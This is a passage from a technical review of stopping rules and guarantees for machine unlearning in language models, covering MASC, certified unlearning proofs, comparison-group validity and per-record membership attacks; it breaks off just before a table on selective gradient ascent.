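Di Gennaro and colleagues propose a method called MASC (margin self-correction), in which a single quantity drives the training and ends it. At each position in a forgotten passage, they compare the correct token with the model's k most probable alternatives, usually ten of them. The margin is

margin = z − log(sum of exp(zⱼ) over the k alternatives),

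where z is the logit of the correct token. A margin of 0 means that the correct token is exactly as probable as the alternatives combined. If q is the correct token's share of the probability held by this small group, then q = 1/(1 + exp(−margin)). Requiring q to be no more than a threshold ρ is therefore the same as requiring the margin to be no more than log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is 0 when ρ is 0.5.

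The training objective penalises each token whose margin exceeds the threshold minus a small buffer. Minimising this penalty lowers the correct token's logit and raises those of the alternatives. Tokens with margins below that level incur no penalty. A separate penalty discourages changes to the model's outputs on retained text.

MASC stops the run the first time the violation rate is at or below a tolerance α. The violation rate is the share of tokens in a passage whose margin exceeds the threshold, averaged over a sample of 8 to 16 forgotten passages. The check uses teacher forcing, so the model doesn't have to generate any text, and it needs no unseen data or retrained model.

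The condition gives a limit on verbatim reproduction. Take a passage of T tokens in which at most a share α of the tokens violate the threshold. Then:

1. At least n tokens satisfy q ≤ ρ, where n is (1 − α)T rounded up to a whole number.
2. The model's actual probability p for a correct token divides by the total over the whole vocabulary, whereas q divides by the total over only k + 1 tokens. The larger total makes p smaller, so p ≤ q ≤ ρ for each of those n tokens.
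3. The probability of the whole passage is the product of its token probabilities. Of these, n are at most ρ and the rest are at most 1.

The probability of the passage is therefore at most ρⁿ. With a threshold of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.1 and 20 tokens, n is 18 and the limit is 0.5¹⁸, or about 4 in a million.

This is a stronger result than any loss limit can provide for a passage, but it applies only when the model samples each token according to its probabilities. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and ten alternatives have 0.05 each. Then q is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, which satisfies a threshold of 0.5, yet the correct token is still the most probable one. If every position looked like this, greedy decoding would reproduce the passage word for word. Comparing the correct token with only the most probable alternative would stop greedy decoding from choosing the correct token at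 positions that satisfy the condition.

The limit also covers only the exact wording. As Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge, a model could state the same fact in other words without violating the limit. And because the rule averages the rate over passages, a model can meet the limit on average while exceeding it on a record it hasn't forgotten.

The settings also matter a great deal. Di Gennaro and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1 for the Harry Potter books, but 0.7 and 0.475 for TOFU. With the TOFU settings, only 11 tokens of a 20-token answer have to satisfy the condition, so the limit is 0.7¹¹, or about 1 in 50. For the news articles, they allowed 55% of tokens to violate the threshold.

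### What MASC achieved

On TOFU, MASC stopped after an average of 80.4 steps, with a standard deviation of 6.5 over five seeds. It took about 88 seconds, while six other methods took between 305 and 983 seconds to run their fixed schedules. Those longer times exclude any work spent choosing among checkpoints. MASC is faster partly because it trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. When Di Gennaro and colleagues updated all the weights, MASC took 141 seconds, still less than half the time of the fastest alternative.

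MASC's stopping point was steady, but the amount of forgetting varied more. One of the TOFU scores measures how little the model's answers to forgotten questions overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 1. MASC averaged 0.629, close to the retrained model's 0.601, but its standard deviation was 0.142, compared with less than 0.03 for the other methods. The small sample used for each check may contribute to this variation. MASC draws new passages each time and stops at the first low reading, so an easy sample can end a run early.

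The table compares MASC with the original and retrained models on MUSE, with every score out of 100.

| Model | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 57.3 | 66.5 | 54.9 |
| News, retrained | 20.3 | 32.6 | 55.3 |
| News, MASC | 1.1 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
| Books, original | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Books, retrained | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
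| Books, MASC | 0.9 | 30.9 | 65.3 |

MASC worked well on the books, except that verbatim recall fell far below the retrained model's. On the news articles, more than half of the retained knowledge was gone before the rule stopped the run. Every other method that hadn't collapsed kept more, with scores from 34.4 to 44.4. The violation rate depends only on the forget set, so it doesn't measure this damage. To prevent it, MASC relies on a penalty for changing the outputs on retained text, which was too weak here. The forget scores also went well past the retrained model's even with a loose tolerance of 55%, so a tighter one would presumably have done more harm.

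MASC didn't make the models statistically similar to retrained ones either. Its forget quality on TOFU was about 3 × 10⁻⁷, higher than the other methods compared but far below the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues require. On the books, where its knowledge scores looked good, the privacy score moved only from −57.3 to −48.9. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that current methods of this kind shouldn't count as privacy guarantees. But they found that rounding the weights to four bits, which can bring back forgotten text in other unlearned models, raised MASC's verbatim recall on the news articles only to 5.8, while SimNPO's rose from 8.0 to 37.6.

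### The threshold as a setting

Building the stopping point into the objective moves the choice of when to stop into the choice of settings. With NPO that setting is mainly β. Wang and colleagues found that NPO's effect on the model levelled off sooner as they raised β from 0.1 to 2. With MASC, the developer sets the threshold, the tolerance and the number of alternatives. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the last of these on TOFU:

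| Alternatives compared | Stopping step | Difference from the correct answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 0.700 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 76 | 0.493 | 0.665 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 0.365 | 0.662 |

Adding alternatives increases their combined probability, so the margin falls even if the correct token's logit doesn't change. With 1,000 alternatives, MASC met its condition eight steps sooner and forgot only about half as much by this measure. We therefore can't conclude much from a low violation rate unless we also know which alternatives the correct token was compared with.

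The tolerance is just as hard to choose. Models predict many tokens of unseen text correctly, so a retrained model's violation rate won't be zero. A tolerance of 0.1 may well require more forgetting than retraining would produce, which would fit the very low verbatim recall on the books. The tolerance could be based on the violation rate measured on similar unseen text. Di Gennaro and colleagues instead set it separately for each benchmark and use it to choose between more forgetting and more retained ability.

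A developer also can't simply use the violation rate to decide when to stop another method. Di Gennaro and colleagues tracked it during TOFU runs of gradient difference and SimNPO, and it stayed close to its starting value, while MASC lowered it steadily. All three methods processed the same number of forget-set tokens, so the other two might have lowered it with more training. But gradient difference, run on its usual schedule, produced answers that differed from the correct ones almost exactly as much as the retrained model's did, at 0.598. A model may be able to stop giving the forgotten answers without a reduction in the margin at most positions, in which case the rule would continue training unnecessarily.

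### Training on the model's own answers

All of these methods train the model away from the forgotten text. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, avoid this with Partial Model Collapse, which needs the forgotten questions but not their answers. Model collapse happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own output, so that rare outputs disappear and the remaining ones become more alike. Partial Model Collapse causes this deliberately, but only for the forgotten questions.

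In each round, the model writes several answers to a question it is meant to forget. The method picks one at random, favouring answers with a higher reward, which can be based, for example, on how much they differ from the original model's answer. The model then trains on the chosen answer and, as usual, on the retain set. Because the model was already fairly likely to give the answers it trains on, nothing drives the correct answer's probability down without limit, and that answer is less likely to stand out as abnormally improbable.

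Scholten and colleagues prove that the rewards of the model's answers converge to the maximum, provided the original model had some chance of giving a top-scoring answer and training in each round is exact. The theorem covers the limit of infinitely many rounds and doesn't establish how close a real model will be after ten or a hundred. The end point also depends on the reward. If the reward favours any answer unlike the original one, the model will learn to avoid answers that a retrained model could have worked out from the retain set.

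## Deriving the number of steps from a proof

Certified unlearning fixes the number of steps before the run begins. The developer specifies how closely the unlearned model must resemble a retrained one, and a proof gives a sufficient number of steps. The developer doesn't have to score the forget set during the run or find unseen data to compare it with. MASC's bound on verbatim reproduction also comes from a proof, but it doesn't compare the model with a retrained one.

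The guarantee concerns probabilities, since these methods add random noise to the weights. Let S be any set of possible models. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, require that

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models exchanged. S could be all the models that some membership test flags as having seen a record. If the test flags 5% of retrained models, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 it can flag at most 13.6% of unlearned ones. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 5.5%. This covers every possible test on the published weights, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

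*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) instead compares the unlearned model with one that went through the same training and unlearning procedure but never saw the record. This definition also works when training involves no randomness. However, a procedure that replaced the weights with random numbers would satisfy it perfectly, so a certificate needs a separate guarantee that the model is still accurate.

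### Descent-to-Delete

Neel and colleagues start with losses shaped like a bowl, which have a single lowest point. They assume three constants for each record's loss. L limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move, m is the least curvature in any direction, and M is the greatest. The argument then has three parts:

1. Deleting one of n records moves the lowest point of the average loss by at most 2L/(mn).
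2. The developer runs gradient descent on the remaining data, starting from the old weights. With a step size of 2/(M + m), each step multiplies the distance to the new lowest point by at most γ = (M − m)/(M + m).
3. After I steps, the developer adds Gaussian noise to every weight and publishes the result. A retrained model with the same noise would be centred almost at the same place, so the noise hides the remaining gap.

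Each deletion also inherits the gap left by the previous one. These leftovers form a geometric series, so the gap never exceeds (4L/(mn)) × γᴵ/(1 − γᴵ). The 2 has become a 4 because the theorem allows the dataset to shrink to half its original size. The noise then needs a standard deviation of

σ = (4√2 L/(mn)) × γᴵ/(1 − γᴵ) / (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √ln(1/δ)).

This example uses L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 0.9, n = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Then γ is 0.8, so each step removes a fifth of the gap. The last column gives the typical length of the whole noise vector for a model with 1,000 weights.

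| Steps per deletion | Largest remaining gap | Noise on each weight | Length of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 0.017 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.00048 | 0.0042 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.000047 | 0.00041 | 0.013 |
| 40 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000047 | 0.00015 |

Every row carries the same guarantee. Even a single step is enough if the developer adds enough noise, so the proof alone doesn't select a number of steps. The developer has to decide how much noise the model can tolerate, and the formula then gives

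I ≥ ln(1 + A/σ) / ln(1/γ),

where A is the noise formula without the factor γᴵ/(1 − γᴵ). Here A is 0.035, and a noise level of 0.001 requires 17 steps.

This version has a catch. The developer keeps the weights from before the noise was added and starts the next deletion from them, and the guarantee doesn't cover that private copy. A developer who wants to keep only the published weights has to recover from the noise each time. For the i-th deletion from a model with d weights, Neel and colleagues prove that it is enough to run

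I + ln(ln(4di/δ)) / ln(1/γ) steps,

provided that I is at least

ln( √(2d) / ((1 − γ)(√(2 ln(2/δ) + ε) − √(2 ln(2/δ)))) ) / ln(1/γ).

In the example, this comes to 47 steps for the first deletion and 49 for the thousandth. The theorem's schedule for retraining from scratch would take 73 steps if the permitted weights lie up to 10 apart, so unlearning saves only about a third of the steps. Each step, in either case, uses the gradient over all the remaining data.

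### Adding noise at every step

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, add noise at every step, both in the original training and in unlearning. Unlearning is then just more noisy training without the deleted record. Training with noise already limits how much one record can affect the distribution of the final weights. If ε₀ is that initial limit, measured by a quantity called Rényi divergence, the limit after K unlearning steps is

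ε ≤ ε₀ × exp(−(R₁ + … + R_K)/α),

where α is a setting of the divergence and each R is the guaranteed progress of one step. When every R is the same, the required number of steps is (α/R) × ln(ε₀/ε). Going from 100 to 1 takes twice as many steps as going from 10 to 1. The initial limit falls with the square of the dataset's size and rises with the square of the number of records deleted together.

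Chien and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, using handwritten digits and features from CIFAR-10 images. One step was enough to certify the removal of a single record, and accuracy stayed close to that of retraining. Removing 100 records together at ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining. This comparison may overstate the advantage of unlearning, because they started training from weights centred on 1,000, far from the trained weights.

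*Langevin Unlearning* also contains a theorem for smooth losses with any number of valleys, as long as the weights stay inside a ball of fixed radius. In principle this includes some neural networks. But if the ball has radius 1 and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight, the guaranteed progress depends on a constant whose upper bound in the theorem is above exp(400). With that bound, the number of steps needed to guarantee even a modest improvement has more than 170 digits. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too loose to use, which is why they tested only logistic regression.

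Other researchers have worked on both the computation each step takes and the shape of the loss. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) uses a formula to find the fewest steps needed for each of 100 successive record replacements, again at ε = 1. Benarroch and colleagues also describe two 2025 methods. Mu and Klabjan return to an earlier training checkpoint, which depends less on the deleted record, and resume training on the remaining data. Koloskova and colleagues certify noisy gradient methods for neural networks. A non-convex loss therefore doesn't rule out a certificate, but both methods set their noise for the worst possible record.

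### When one step of gradient ascent is enough

Unlike the methods above, gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves a result about this method for binary classifiers.

Their starting point is that long training pushes such a classifier towards the solution with the widest margin between the classes. For a linear classifier, the weights of that solution are a sum over the training records,

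w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + …,

where x is a record, y is its label (+1 or −1) and λ is its contribution. The gradient of the loss on one record points along that record, so a single ascent step of the right size removes its term from the sum.

In a small example, training on two records, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1, gives the weights (1, 1). To forget the second record, the step should subtract (0, 1). This leaves (1, 0), the same weights that training on the first record alone would give, and the forgotten record now scores 0, which indicates neither label. Half the step leaves (1, 0.5), which is under-forgetting because the classifier still labels the record correctly. Twice the step leaves (1, −1), which is over-forgetting because the classifier now labels the record incorrectly.

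The example works because the two records are at right angles, so removing one doesn't disturb the other. The theorem requires all records in real data to have about the same length and any two to be nearly at right angles, with an inner product close to zero. The limit on the inner product tightens as the number of records grows. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), it also tightens with the number of units. The model must also have trained almost to convergence. One step can also remove a group of records if each has its own step size.

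Melamed and colleagues tested the step size on a small network trained on ten points in 1,000 dimensions. When the step size was far from the calculated one, the network came less close to meeting the conditions for a retrained model. If the ten points were random, their inner products would typically be around 0.03, more than a hundred times what the theorem allows, so the result may hold under less strict conditions than the proof requires. But it is a weaker guarantee than a certificate, because success means only that the weights point in nearly the same direction as a solution for the remaining data. Melamed and colleagues call this a necessary condition for unlearning and leave its connection to membership inference for later work.

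### Stopping when sampling error dominates

In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) give another reason to stop. They assume the developer has the trained model, the forget set and only a random sample of the remaining data.

At the end of training, the gradients on the forget set and the retain set cancel out, so if the forget-set gradient is g, the retain-set gradient is −g. In a retrained model, the retain-set gradient would be zero. The developer should therefore move the weights until the retain-set gradient, estimated from the sample, has changed by g. Because g is calculated only once, at the original weights, the updates shrink to zero at a finite point. Gradient ascent has no such point because it recalculates g at every step.

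For squared loss, Xie and colleagues split the remaining error into two parts. One is the error that retraining would have anyway, and the other is the cost of unlearning from a sample:

error ≲ √(p/N) + ωΔ√(p/s).

Here p is the number of coefficients, N the number of remaining records, s the size of the sample, ω the forget set's share of all the data, and Δ the distance between the forget set's true coefficients and those of the remaining records. In one of the paper's simulations, p was 50, N was 20,000, s was 4,000, Δ was 2 and the forget set had 1,000 records. Leaving out constant factors, the first part is 0.05 and the second is 0.011. Without unlearning, the bias would be about 0.095.

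Running gradient descent for too few steps adds a third error, which shrinks by a constant factor with each step. Once it is well below the other two, further steps barely reduce the total error. Xie and colleagues prove that reaching that point takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of s, so increasing the sample from 1,000 records to 100,000 requires only about two-thirds more steps. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no other method with the same information can improve on the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. In their analysis, gradient difference, even with its best setting, does no better than ignoring the trained model and fitting a new regression to the sample.

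They aim to correct the bias that unwanted data introduced and don't require the result to be indistinguishable from retraining. This goal suits developers who want to remove bad records better than those obliged to delete someone's data.

### What blocks the way to language models

Adding weights to a model increases the number of steps relatively little. In the Descent-to-Delete example, going from 1,000 weights to eight billion requires about 36 more steps to keep the noise vector the same length. This calculation assumes that the constants don't change and that the loss is still bowl-shaped.

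A language model's loss isn't convex. It has many low points, so deleting a record no longer moves a single optimum by a known distance, and the first part of the argument fails. For a convex loss with flat directions, Neel and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to supply the missing curvature. This would work for a loss with many low points only if the penalty were strong enough to flatten them, and a penalty that strong would probably make the model unusable.

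The constants are also unknown, and a wrong guess makes the certificate false. If the least curvature in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten steps would close 20% of the gap instead of 89%, and the deletion could have moved the optimum ten times as far. Nothing in the run would reveal the mistake. Assuming convergence is just as risky. Benarroch and colleagues tested a one-step method whose guarantee is tight only for a fully trained model. After 1,000 training steps, its ε was about 4,000, which is too large to guarantee anything.

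Most of these methods need the remaining data at every step, which for a language model means most of the training corpus. Xie and colleagues' method needs only a sample, but their optimality proof covers squared loss. Langevin unlearning also requires noise during the original training, so a developer can't apply its guarantee to a model trained without that noise.

Noise also makes the model less accurate. Benarroch and colleagues trained a linear model to estimate distances in photographs of rooms, using features from a fixed image network. At ε = 0.1, noise set for the worst-case record gave a typical error of 4.5 metres, which is too large to be useful in a room. Setting the noise separately for each deleted record reduced the error to between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the records they tried. The noise a record needed depended on how strongly it had influenced the weights throughout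 training, and it varied about tenfold among five selected records. The researchers don't yet know how to control that influence in deep networks.

### What a restricted proof can still teach

Defenders of this work can answer that a proof in a simple setting shows which quantities matter. Nearly all of these results depend on the size of the forget set, and those for Descent-to-Delete also depend on the curvature of the loss. The other results add how much the records overlap, how different the forget set is from the rest of the data, and how strongly each record affected training. A developer can estimate some of these quantities for a language model, and they fit what happens in practice. Jang and colleagues found that some passages took much longer to forget than others, which is less surprising given a tenfold difference between records in a linear model.

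The reply is partly fair, but the best batch size can differ between methods. In Langevin unlearning, larger batches of deletions save steps. With 100 records to remove, batches of 20 took 40% fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete, while batches of five could take more. With gradient ascent on language models, however, Jang and colleagues found that small groups did far less damage. Langevin unlearning trains on the remaining data throughout, so a bigger batch mainly means the model has further to move. Plain gradient ascent has no such training to preserve what else the model has learned, so a developer who took the batch size from the proof would have chosen the more damaging option.

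## Is the comparison with unseen data valid?

Because language models have no usable certificate, a developer who wants to match retraining usually has to compare the forget set with unseen data. Jang and colleagues' thresholds, SCRUB's rewinding and H2DF's band of losses all rely on this comparison. If the unseen records are a poor guide to how a retrained model would behave on the forget set, a run can hit its target exactly and still stop too early or too late.

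### Checking the comparison group

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested such a comparison on models that had never been fine-tuned on the forget set. They used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two public text collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (passages from books). Both collections label each text by whether language models probably saw it in pretraining, the initial training on general text. For each pairing of model and collection, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 texts labelled as probably seen. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on only 800 of those texts, which made it an exact retrained model for the other 200.

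The comparison group was 300 texts that were labelled as probably unseen and not used in fine-tuning. For each text, Gulati and Wunder divided the model's loss by the base model's loss, so that a text wouldn't stand out merely because it was hard to predict. The retrained model was fine-tuned on neither group, so its AUC should have been close to 0.5. Before their main runs, they decided to accept values from 0.45 to 0.55. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

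| Texts | Model | AUC after exact retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | Llama | 0.474 |
| ArxivMIA | Qwen | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | Llama | 0.122 |
| BookMIA | Qwen | 0.257 |

The comparison worked for the abstracts but not for the books. Training lowers the ratio of losses, so an AUC near 0, rather than near 1, should mean that the forget set looks like training data. By this measure, a model retrained from scratch without the books still appeared to have been trained on them.

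The likely reason is that the two groups of books came from different populations. Fine-tuning on 800 passages from one population helps the model predict other passages from it, including the forgotten ones. Suppose the base model has a loss of 3.0 on two passages, one from each population. Fine-tuning might lower the loss to 2.7 on the passage that resembles the training books and to 2.9 on the other. The ratios of fine-tuned loss to base loss are then 0.90 and 0.97, so the test can separate the passages even though the model was fine-tuned on neither.

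Gulati and Wunder then replaced the comparison group with 300 unused passages from the same pool as the forget set. With the same Qwen models and limits, the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this repair only after seeing the failure and didn't repeat it with Llama, so it covers one setting. It doesn't show that every membership test on BookMIA is invalid. The passages also differed from the abstracts in length, so the contrast between the two collections could have other causes. But the repair changed only the comparison group, so a mismatch with the original group is the best explanation for the Qwen result.

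A stopping rule based on the original group would have caused severe over-forgetting. To reach an AUC of 0.5, the developer would have had to raise the loss on the forgotten passages well above its value after retraining, until it was similar to the loss on books from the other population. With the opposite mismatch, the run would stop too early.

A check on the base model would have missed the problem, because before fine-tuning the AUC between the two groups was about 0.460 for the books and 0.463 for the abstracts, both inside the accepted range. The difference between the groups mattered only after the model had trained on related passages.

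Gulati and Wunder had matched passages because they fine-tuned on only part of the pool. A company that trains on every customer's messages has none left, and messages from later customers may differ in topic or style. Perplexity targets taken from newer papers, code and books may have the same problem. It is safest to set aside a random sample before training, but that is too late for models that have already been trained.

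Duplicate questions can also make this comparison invalid. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) reports that MMBench, a popular test for models that answer questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. A random split therefore leaves about half of the forget questions also in the retain set. A retrained model would still learn those answers, so its accuracy on unseen questions wouldn't show how well it should do on the forgotten ones.

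After correcting this and other errors, Khan and colleagues compared 234 unlearned models with retrained ones. They measured how far each model's accuracy on the forget and retain sets was from the retrained model's, and how well a membership attack could tell forgotten questions from unseen ones. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.06. A less successful attack therefore did not reliably indicate that a model's accuracy was closer to the retrained model's.

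### Testing membership, shift and ability together

Even with a well-matched comparison group, an AUC near 0.5 can reflect general damage rather than forgetting. On the matched BookMIA passages, gradient difference, run aggressively, reached an AUC of 0.501, closer to 0.5 than the retrained model's 0.523. But the model had collapsed in two of the three runs and had lost too much ability in all three.

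Gulati and Wunder therefore require each checkpoint to pass several tests at once. One of them, the targeted shift, compares the change in loss with the change that retraining produces:

shift = (loss after unlearning − loss before) / (forget-set loss after retraining − forget-set loss before).

The denominator always comes from the forget set, while the numerator can come from either the forget set or the retain set. A checkpoint passes if:

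- the membership AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55, using a comparison group on which the retrained model also passed;
- the shift is at least 0.5 on the forget set and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set;
- perplexity has risen by no more than 10% on both retained and held-out text;
- the run finished without an infinite loss or a loss above 20 on any batch.

For example, suppose the forget-set loss is 2.0 before unlearning, 2.4 after retraining and 2.3 in the candidate. The shift is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which passes. If the retain-set loss rises from 2.00 to 2.05, its shift is 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, which also passes. Perplexity on the retain set then rises by exp(0.05) − 1, or about 5%.

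In this example, the shift limit on the retain set is slightly stricter than the 10% perplexity limit, because it lets the loss rise by only 0.08, which is an 8.3% rise in perplexity. If retraining raised the forget-set loss by more than about 0.48, the perplexity limit would be stricter.

The forget-set shift has no upper limit. A candidate with a forget-set loss of 4.0 would have a shift of 5 and pass that part of the test, so the membership test has to detect over-forgetting. This is another reason to make sure the comparison group is sound.

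Gulati and Wunder also measured how much the forget-set loss shifts without any unlearning. Repeating the original fine-tuning with a different random seed gave average shifts of 0.001 on the abstracts and −0.008 on the books. Training the model further on 200 new texts gave 0.132 and 0.063. The required shift of 0.5 is well above all of these, but a developer who saw a shift of 0.1 could easily mistake the effect of a routine update for forgetting. The same update reduced the shift for the retrained models from 1 to 0.911 and 0.947, so a retrained model becomes a less accurate reference if only one of the two models being compared has received later updates.

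These tests need a retrained model, so they can't serve as an everyday stopping rule. Gulati and Wunder propose doing a limited number of retraining runs to validate the measurements, then using those measurements to judge methods that need less compute.

### Three methods under the joint test

With Llama on the abstracts, the retrained models passed every test in all three runs. Gulati and Wunder then tried gradient difference, NPO with retain training, and SCRUB, with at most 100 updates each. None of the settings passed.

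With gradient difference, four of seven learning rates gave an average AUC within the accepted range. All four failed on ability, with average retain-set perplexity between 12.7 and 49 million times its original value. Weaker settings shifted the forget set too little. In a later attempt at a learning rate of 0.000026, the average results passed the shift and perplexity tests, but only one of the three checkpoints passed both, and none passed the membership test. No NPO or SCRUB checkpoint passed all the tests either.

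The attempt at 0.000026 shows why the tests have to apply to each checkpoint separately. One run can forget enough while another keeps enough ability, so their average can pass both tests even if neither run does.

These failures don't rule out the methods in general. Both models were small, and Gulati and Wunder trained only low-rank matrices added to the model rather than all the weights. A finer search over learning rates and steps might find a checkpoint that passes. Retraining took 150 steps and the original fine-tuning took 186, so shorter training may explain part of the difference between the two models.

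A checkpoint that passed would be protected only against this test on the released model. An insider with copies of the model from before and after unlearning can look for the records whose loss changed most. Gulati and Wunder tried this on exactly retrained models, and their two best detectors told deleted records from retained ones with an AUC of at least 0.99. They estimate that if about one record in a hundred had been deleted, 37% to 79% of the flagged records would be deleted ones. No stopping point can prevent this, because even perfect unlearning changes the model's loss on the deleted records.

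### What an average can hide

Most stopping rules based on unseen data compare averages over the whole forget set, so they can miss a text that the model still remembers. Suppose a forget set has ten texts of equal length, and the model has completely forgotten nine but remembers every token of the tenth. MASC's violation rate would be 0 for the nine texts and 1 for the tenth. The average would be 0.1, which meets the tolerance that Di Gennaro and colleagues used for the Harry Potter books. Sampling makes such a text even easier to miss. If the model still fully remembered one text out of a hundred, a random sample of ten would leave it out 90% of the time.

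In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) found a similar spread in practice. They used gradient ascent to remove 32 passages of 200 tokens from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, stopping when average memorization accuracy had fallen to the 33% that Jang and colleagues measured on unseen text. At that point, five of the passages were still above 60% and eight were below 10%, so the average did not show whether a particular person's data had been forgotten.

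The eight passages with low scores are also a problem. To test for over-forgetting, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou altered some words in each text and compared the model's loss on the original with its loss on the altered versions. If the model has over-forgotten a text, its loss on the original is abnormally high by comparison. After gradient ascent on 128 emails, this difference separated the emails from 128 unseen texts more clearly than it had before unlearning. The unseen texts were chat dialogues, so the two groups also differed in genre, but they did so before unlearning too, so this doesn't explain why the separation grew.

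Some variation is normal, since unseen texts also differ in how predictable they are. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou count passages outside an empirically chosen range of 15% to 60% as outliers. A fairer count would subtract the share of similar unseen passages that also fall outside the range. The share of outliers may also shrink as the forget set grows. When they removed 256 passages at once, gradient ascent left an average of 11.6 outliers, a much smaller share than in their experiments with 32 passages.

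### Attacks on individual records

Matching the whole distribution of scores as well as the average would remove most of these outliers, but it wouldn't guarantee that each record has the right score. Suppose models that never saw two pictures give their correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. If unlearning leaves the first picture at 0.4 and the second at 0.9, the distribution matches exactly, but someone who knows what score to expect for each picture would find both scores suspicious.

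Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack, U-LiRA, that uses this kind of knowledge. Ordinary attacks apply the same rule to every record, such as a single cut-off on the loss. U-LiRA creates a separate rule for each one:

1. Train many models on random parts of the data, so that some have seen the record and others haven't. Make the models that have seen it unlearn it.
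2. Record the probability that each model gives to the correct label, and put it on a log-odds scale.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that unlearned the record and another to those from models that never saw it.
4. Check which curve better explains the value from the model under attack.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They had each classifier separately unlearn 40 forget sets of 200 pictures from a single class, producing 10,240 unlearned models. They removed failed runs before attacking the models. For SCRUB, a successful run had to keep accuracy high on the retain set and bring accuracy on the forget set close to accuracy on unseen pictures of the same class. The SCRUB models they attacked had therefore already passed a comparison with unseen data.

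Before unlearning, ordinary attacks and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. Against SCRUB and a method that encourages sparse weights, the best ordinary attack was right less than 55% of the time, which would usually count as successful unlearning. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the best ordinary attack, so an advantage of four points, for example, would become eight to twelve.

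This is strong evidence that an average match doesn't show that each record is forgotten. Unlearning lowered the risk for most of the forgotten pictures but raised it for some. With both methods, more than half of the pictures in the retain set also became easier to identify, perhaps because further training on them made the models overfit. However, the two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs little compute may be good enough for choosing between methods.

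Chance also affects the risk to each picture. For one picture, Hayes and colleagues trained and unlearned 100 models that differed only in the order of their training batches. U-LiRA correctly identified the picture as a forgotten one in 90 of the 100. A developer who attacks one model and finds a record safe can't assume that it will be safe the next time the same procedure runs.

The U-LiRA attack assumes that the attacker knows the training procedure and has similar data, which few outsiders would. Its bell curves can also fit the data badly. For one CIFAR-10 picture, U-LiRA was right 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, but a version with more flexible curves was right 55.6% of the time. So even when a strong attack fails, that doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

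### Different texts, different stopping points

Hayes and colleagues also tested a language model, PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus three sets of 100 examples: random strings, invented private facts and false answers. They then tried to remove one set at a time and attacked the model after each of ten epochs.

The best stopping point depended on the kind of text. When unlearning consisted of training only on the retained examples, the random strings were hardest to identify after two epochs. By the tenth epoch, their losses had risen so far that the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning. For the private facts, attack accuracy fell slowly and was still near 80% after ten epochs. If a forget set contained both kinds of text, stopping at epoch 2 would leave the private facts exposed, and continuing to epoch 10 would expose the strings again.

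Individual texts of the same kind also differ in how hard they are to remove. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, removed single texts under identical settings and the same stopping condition, and counted the updates each one needed. The number varied from text to text, but the order of the texts from easiest to hardest was broadly the same across unlearning methods, which suggests that difficulty depends mainly on the text. Texts that appeared often in training, or that already had a high probability under the model, were harder to remove.

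Feng and colleagues propose estimating this difficulty in advance by adding small random changes to the weights and measuring the relative change in the text's log probability. If this relative change is small, the text will probably be hard to remove. The estimate could help a developer plan a run, but it doesn't provide a target for each text.

### Dropping texts as the model forgets them

If texts need different numbers of updates, one remedy is to stop training on each text once the model has forgotten it. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou do this with selective gradient ascent. After each epoch, they measure memorization accuracy for every passage and continue only with those above 70%. If no passage is above 70% but the average is still higher than for unseen text, they train on only the most memorized passage until the average falls to the unseen-text level.

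The table compares this with ordinary gradient ascent on 32 passages, with results averaged over five samples. The dialogue score is the word-overlap measure Jang and colleagues used.

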